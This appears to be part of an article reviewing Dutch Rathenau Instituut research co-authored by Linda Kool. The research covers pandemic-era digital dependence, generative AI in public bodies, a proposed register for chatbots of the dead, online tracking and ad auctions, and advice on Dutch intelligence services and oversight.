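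Their other example was education. Schools suddenly had to move lessons online, and many pupils had no laptop at home. Google handed out free laptops with its own school software, which increased its market share. In March 2021 the Ministry of Education warned about the data this software collected, such as when pupils logged in and which functions they used. Van Est and Kool also saw a danger that received less attention, that a school that cannot easily leave a supplier may face higher prices and gradually lose its say over what and how it teaches.

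They summed up the government's approach as "first do, then think". This is a little harsh on the schools, which they acknowledge had no time to think first. Their criticism of the app is stronger, since the cabinet chose to announce it before deciding what it was for, though they give no figures on infections traced or missed. Van Est co-wrote the ethical analysis that the essay cites for the improved second phase.

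The essay is most persuasive about what should happen after the emergency. Van Est and Kool asked whether the hastily built systems were temporary or permanent. They compared them to a dyke, which a country can strengthen in quiet years and use when the water rises. They urged the government to:

- keep the benefits of remote work, care and teaching, while looking for a good mix of digital and face-to-face contact;
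- set clear goals and moments of evaluation for digital experiments, and involve people other than the usual parties;
- insist on binding terms from large technology companies, or choose other suppliers;
- work out in advance what part digital tools should play in the next pandemic.

The institute had given the House similar advice earlier in 2021. It warned that a coronavirus pass would affect fundamental rights and said the government should regularly check whether the pass was still necessary.

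### Later advice on generative AI and public bodies

Five years later, dependence on large technology companies had become a central issue in Dutch politics. The Rathenau Instituut's *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, a policy note for the cabinet that took office under Rob Jetten in 2026, revisits the subjects of *De stand van digitaal Nederland*. It gives the institute's position, which is not necessarily Kool's own.

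The note covers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request and was hardly part of the 2020 debate. Dutch public bodies were using it much more, and much of that use relied on American models. The tax and customs authorities had decided to move to Microsoft's online office software, although the government wanted to become less dependent on such suppliers. The institute blamed unclear goals and a gap between policy and daily practice. It advised the government to change its purchasing practices and to list alternatives for organisations that want to switch.

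In education, the institute thought generative AI was creating new problems, and it warned that digital "solutions" can hide old ones such as the shortage of teachers. For chatbots that imitate human relationships, it called for additional legal protection and stricter rules on use, because such chatbots affect human dignity. This was firmer than its 2020 advice on workplace monitoring, which put public discussion first. The institute also opposed any simplification of European digital law that would weaken citizens' rights.

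### Advisory seats and the kind of AI risk she studies

Kool's profile at the Rathenau Instituut lists her as a member of UNESCO's expert group on AI and of the digital transition committee of the Social and Economic Council (SER), in which employers, unions and independent experts advise the Dutch government. The SER seat fits her research because *Valued at work* left much of the follow-up to employers and unions. The profile gives no dates or publications for either position, so they indicate her standing in the field but not any particular influence on policy.

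In 2019 the government had already asked the council a related question, about sensors that measure workers' exposure to dangerous substances. The council advised employers to consider beforehand whether such measurements are necessary, effective and proportionate. No evidence links that advice to Kool's committee.

Her work on AI in these years concerns systems that organisations already use. It describes the danger that managers and officials trust a system too much, or hand decisions to a supplier they cannot control. These works contain no statement from her on the separate concern that advanced AI might escape human control.

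## Research on personal data: online tracking, chatbots of the dead and intelligence services

In 2025 Kool co-wrote three works about the data that people leave behind: a newspaper article on chatbots that imitate the dead, a report on online tracking, and a report on the future of the Dutch intelligence services. She wrote the article with her colleague Bo Hijstek, and both were part of the larger teams that wrote the two reports for the institute.

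### A register for chatbots of the dead

To imitate a dead person, a developer usually starts with a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible sentences. The developer then adds the person's emails, text messages and social media posts, either by training the model further on them or by letting it look up passages during a conversation. The developer can also use recordings to copy the person's voice, and photos and videos to create a moving face. The chatbot answers in the first person and in the dead person's style. When the data contain no answer, its reply is a guess. Microsoft holds a patent on such a chatbot.

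In *Wil je niet dat je straks voortleeft als digitale reïncarnatie?*, an opinion article for the newspaper Trouw, Kool and Hijstek (2025) argued that people should decide during their lives whether a chatbot may imitate them after death. They wanted the government to provide a register for these choices, modelled on the organ donation register.

The proposed register would fill a gap. Van Dam explained in *Helpt 'grief tech' in het rouwproces* that in the Netherlands, the protection of someone's personal data ends at death and the relatives then decide. People who don't want to be made into a chatbot can tell their relatives, but the relatives may ignore the wish and a company may never hear of it. The register would give companies one place to check.

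Much depends on what happens to people who record no choice. In the Dutch organ donor register, they are counted as having "no objection" and become donors. That rule has a strong justification because organs are scarce and save lives, but a chatbot of a dead relative has no comparable benefit. Silence is also a poor guide to what people want. In Orgaandonatie.nl's *My choice in the Donor Register doesn't really align with my values* (2026), a woman called Marjolein explains that she became a donor because she found the choice so hard that she did nothing.

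Treating silence as refusal seems better, at least for commercial chatbots, because people who want a digital afterlife, unlike those who have never thought about it, have a reason to register. However, some families would miss out on a chatbot the dead person would gladly have allowed. Dutch copyright law shows the risk of treating silence as consent. Artists can object when someone mutilates their work, but this right ends at death unless they have named someone in a will or codicil to exercise it.

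The wishes of relatives are harder to fit into the donor model. Members of the House of Representatives (2024) warned that unclear "no objection" entries lead to very difficult conversations between doctors and families, some of them traumatic. Those conversations are soon over, but a chatbot can stay in use for years. One child may want it while another cannot bear it, and a register showing whether the dead person agreed would not settle their disagreement.

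Even when a person has recorded their consent to a chatbot of themselves after death, questions remain about the family. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* describes a thought experiment in which a company contacts a mourner, unasked, because the dead relative had ordered a chatbot, and offers unlimited conversations for a small monthly fee. The relative's consent would not make it acceptable to contact the mourner this way. Lonneke Lenferink, a researcher at the Dutch victim support fund, told van Dam that nobody yet knows for whom such conversations work. The messages used to create a chatbot also contain the words of friends and colleagues, who may still be alive and have privacy rights of their own.

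A register of people's wishes about chatbots of the dead would be harder to enforce than the organ donor register. Only hospitals transplant organs, and doctors check the register first, whereas anyone with a relative's old messages and a general-purpose chatbot can make a rough imitation at home. The chatbot register could bind companies, but families would mostly use it to learn what the dead person wanted.

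The institute later discussed these chatbots with citizens. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel* (2026), many participants feared that AI would seem to offer social contact while subtly weakening it. They wanted the government to help people deal with new technology as well as regulate it.

### How online tracking works

Besides private messages, people leave records of what they read, search for and buy. Companies already trade in these records on a large scale. They obtain them through online tracking, which means following people's behaviour across websites and apps, mostly to sell targeted advertising.

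In February 2024 The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation that wanted a ban on tracking, presented a petition to the House of Representatives arguing that European law did not protect citizens well enough. The House's Committee for Digital Affairs then asked the institute to investigate. The committee's questions included whether the Netherlands could introduce a national ban and when a user's consent counts as informed.

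Das, Wals and colleagues answered the committee in June 2025 with *De prijs van gratis internet* ("The price of free internet"). Djurre Das had worked with Kool on workplace monitoring. The other main authors were Francisca Wals, Hijstek and Vincent Lagendijk, with Kool listed last. They studied the literature and interviewed scientists, policymakers, politicians and interest groups. Joost Gerritsen again helped with the legal analysis.

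Tracking needs an identifier, a piece of information that distinguishes one user from all others over time and need not be a name. A cookie can serve as an identifier, but it belongs to one browser and cannot be used to follow someone to another device. An email address or a Google account can connect someone's phone and laptop. A "fingerprint" combines trivial details, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, which together single out almost every user. Browsers send these details even in private mode, and users can do little about it. People who install unusual privacy software may become easier to recognise.

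Website and app developers usually add the trackers themselves. App developers, for example, use ready-made code from other companies to save work. That code can often read everything the app can, including the user's location or photos if the user has given the app access to them.

Data brokers buy such data and combine them with other sources, such as the land registry and social media profiles. Large brokers such as Acxiom and Oracle have said they hold between 11,000 and 30,000 pieces of information per internet user. Algorithms use the data to estimate a person's interests, health, religion or financial position, and then calculate how likely that person is to respond to an advertisement.

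These estimates help to set the price of advertising space. On many websites, an automated auction takes place each time someone opens a page:

1. The website offers its empty advertising space on an ad exchange, an online marketplace for such space.
2. Software working for advertisers looks at data about the visitor, or about the page, and decides how much to bid.
3. The exchange finds a buyer and the winning advertisement appears, all within a fraction of a second.
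4. Trackers record whether the visitor clicks or buys something, which helps advertisers judge whether the advertisement worked.

Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, run the auctions for ad space on their own platforms and supply the data themselves. Smaller websites mostly depend on the exchanges, where several intermediaries each take a share of the money.

### Harms and gaps in the law

A loss of privacy can endanger someone's safety or livelihood. A conservative group bought data originating from Grindr, a gay dating app, to find out which priests might be gay. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a buyer with no interest in advertising can use the same market to expose individuals.

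Advertisers can also exploit people's weaknesses. In 2024, a German consumer organisation called for a ban on tracking because companies were profiling people by traits such as gambling addiction, shopping addiction and obesity. Profiles can lead to unequal treatment, for instance when a seller adjusts a price to what it thinks someone will pay.

Das and colleagues cited Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data around the 2016 American elections, as an example of the danger to democracy. The scandal showed that a campaign could obtain personal data on a huge scale and use them to target messages. It is much weaker evidence that those messages changed many votes.

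The European General Data Protection Regulation and cookie consent rules already restrict online tracking. A newer European law bans online platforms from showing personalised advertisements to minors and from using sensitive data, such as someone's religion, to personalise advertisements.

Das and colleagues found that many companies did not comply with the law. Some websites and apps tracked people before they consented or after they refused. Many others asked for consent through confusing banners. Kool's cookie study had found similar problems in 2011, before most of these laws existed. Companies also could not always tell from the law whether they needed consent or when consent was free and informed.

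Stricter enforcement would help users whose refusal a company ignores, but it would do less for those who click "accept" to dismiss a banner and so share their data with more than a hundred companies. Consent has become an even weaker safeguard since 2011, because the chain of companies is longer and fingerprinting is harder to see than a cookie.

### The alternatives and the government's reply

Das and colleagues described three policy directions. The government could improve the current system by informing users, clarifying the law and spending more on supervision. They doubted that this would reduce the harm enough, and called for a serious debate about two larger changes.

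One larger change is contextual advertising, in which the content of the page determines the advertisement. A shoe company can advertise next to an article about marathon training without knowing anything about the reader. The other is to make people pay for online services or go without them, as they do with most things offline. This differs from the "pay-or-okay" model, in which users either pay or accept tracking. The European Commission had ruled against Meta's version. Both changes would require European rules that restrict or ban tracking.

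A website that switches from tracking to contextual advertising on its own may earn less, because advertisers pay more for personalised advertisements than for ones that everybody sees. A general ban on tracking could have a different effect, since advertisers could no longer move their money to a competitor that still tracked people, and some of the intermediaries that take a share of the revenue might disappear. Das and colleagues noted that recent experiments with contextual advertising were promising but that many companies remained unconvinced.

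Paid services raise a fairness problem because some people could not afford them. Das and colleagues suggested looking into financial support for these groups. Public money would then partly replace the personal data that people now give up in exchange for online services, and somebody would have to decide which services deserve funding.

The state secretary for digitalisation, Eddie van Marum, replied on 19 December 2025 in the Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He agreed that tracking carried risks for individuals and society, but said that personalised advertising could also benefit consumers and businesses. He wrote that a ban would affect small firms that use such advertising to find customers, and might also push websites towards paywalls, limiting free access to information. He acknowledged that the size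 of these effects was uncertain.

Van Marum also pointed out that the contextual advertising and paid services in the advice are not really separate policies, since both depend on restricting personalisation. Once such a restriction existed, each website could choose advertising, payment or a mixture. STER, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcasters, and The New York Times already used such alternatives.

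The state secretary wanted further research and European cooperation before deciding on a ban, but named no researcher or deadline in the letter. Meanwhile, the cabinet would keep the current system. It had set aside €500,000 for extra supervision of cookies and tracking from 2024 to 2026, and €350,000 a year from 2027. It was preparing a bill to bring this supervision together at the Data Protection Authority. In Brussels it had asked for simpler cookie rules that would help users make more effective choices.

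Van Marum also promised public dialogues to make people more aware of tracking. But awareness is of limited use against fingerprinting, which users can hardly block even if they understand it. The cabinet had thus accepted most of the analysis by Das and colleagues but chosen the measure they trusted least. Caution about a ban is reasonable given the uncertain effects, and, as Das and colleagues had said, the Netherlands could not easily introduce one alone.

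### Intelligence services in 2035

Das and colleagues largely left intelligence services out of their study, although these services also collect data online. Kool's next report dealt with them directly. The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) had asked the institute how digital technology would change the way people interact and what this would mean for the service's work.

In *Signalen voor de toekomst* ("Signals for the future", 2025), Wals, Bart Karstens, Hijstek and Kool looked ahead to 2035. They expected online and offline life to merge further and people to form new relationships with machines. A lonely person might become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend. Smart glasses might send a question asked at a café table to several group chats, starting a second conversation there. Some of these changes would produce more data for an intelligence service to find.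 Others, such as the spread of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message, would make communication harder to intercept.

The team studied technological, social, economic, political and legal trends, consulted security experts, and combined the trends into four scenarios. It did not try to predict which changes would prevail.

| Scenario | Who controls digital technology | The Netherlands in 2035 |
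| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens decide | Citizens, supported by effective EU rules | People spend less time on screens and trust each other more, but the economy stagnates |
| Corporate control | Large technology companies | New gadgets are popular and data plentiful, but Europe has lost much of its independence |
| Growing totalitarianism | The state | After attacks by Russia and Iran, the government controls data traffic and distrust grows |
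| Sharp fragmentation | No single party | Power blocs oppose each other, and groups withdraw to closed platforms where new forms of extremism develop |

Wals and colleagues examined what the intelligence services would face in each of the four scenarios, then looked for advice that would make sense in all of them, which they called "no regrets". For example, human informants matter both when data are scarce and when there is so much data that analysts may miss the important part. The team therefore advised the services not to rely blindly on technical methods.

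They also advised lawmakers to limit the use of new data sources and powerful methods of analysis, and to add legal safeguards for cooperation with companies and other organisations. The case for limits varies more across the scenarios. The limits would seldom matter if citizens shared little data. They would matter most under a government that wanted total control, but such a government could also repeal them. The better argument for acting early is that lawmakers can think more calmly before an attack than after one.

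Although the AIVD commissioned the study, the advice does not suggest that Wals and colleagues were too sympathetic to the service's wish for more freedom. They accepted that the services needed to adapt, but saw supervision as a way for the services to account for their actions in a democracy. They also questioned whether every new threat was a matter for an intelligence service. Someone who radicalises alone may need mental health care sooner, although closer cooperation between care workers and spies could threaten citizens' rights.

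### The advice on the intelligence law

The report appeared while the government planned to revise the Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017. Voters had rejected that law in an advisory referendum in 2018, after opponents called it a "dragnet law". An evaluation committee found in 2021 that the law did not fit the technical complexity of the services' work. A temporary law of 2024 gave the services more room in investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, and parts of it serve as a model for the new act.

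In August 2026, before a committee debate on 3 September, the institute presented the report's advice to parliament in a message titled *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), which lists no individual author. According to the message, the government had last updated the House on the revision in June 2025.

The institute's main argument concerned proportionality, the rule that an intrusion must be in proportion to the threat. The services stressed that threats were growing, which can justify greater intrusions. The institute replied that the possible intrusions were growing too. Chatbots, smart glasses and devices that measure brain activity produce more intimate data than older technology did. AI can search very large datasets for threats, which puts more innocent people under scrutiny. Yet the 2017 act has no stronger safeguards for intimate data or for more powerful analysis. The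 institute called for better safeguards but did not specify them.

It was more specific about oversight. One Dutch body, the TIB, assesses whether the services may use certain powers before they use them. Another, the CTIVD, supervises the services during and after an operation. The temporary law moved some of the work from the TIB to the CTIVD. In one case, it dropped prior assessment of the automated analysis of intercepted metadata to identify people or organisations. These metadata show who communicated with whom and when.

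The institute warned that later supervision cannot undo an intrusion. It may not save work either, because a supervisor must search for wrongdoing instead of judging a clearly described request. There were other ways to speed up the process. The TIB already had a quick test and an emergency procedure, and it had found that many of the requests it refused contained careless, avoidable mistakes.

The 2025 report was somewhat more open to reorganising oversight, which it said could achieve a great deal, but it also questioned whether supervision during an operation would work well and protect citizens' rights. The 2026 message put more weight on those doubts.

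The institute also asked parliament to debate how far the AIVD's task should extend. The service defines extremism by its ideological motives, but some newer forms have no clear ideology. With a broader definition, the service could detect lone attackers sooner, but it could also end up monitoring legitimate activists or taking on criminal cases that belong to the police. The institute also wanted the government to act earlier on causes of radicalisation such as psychological problems and poor economic prospects. It found the new cabinet's prevention plans still too vague and urged the government to connect them with the shortages in mental health care.
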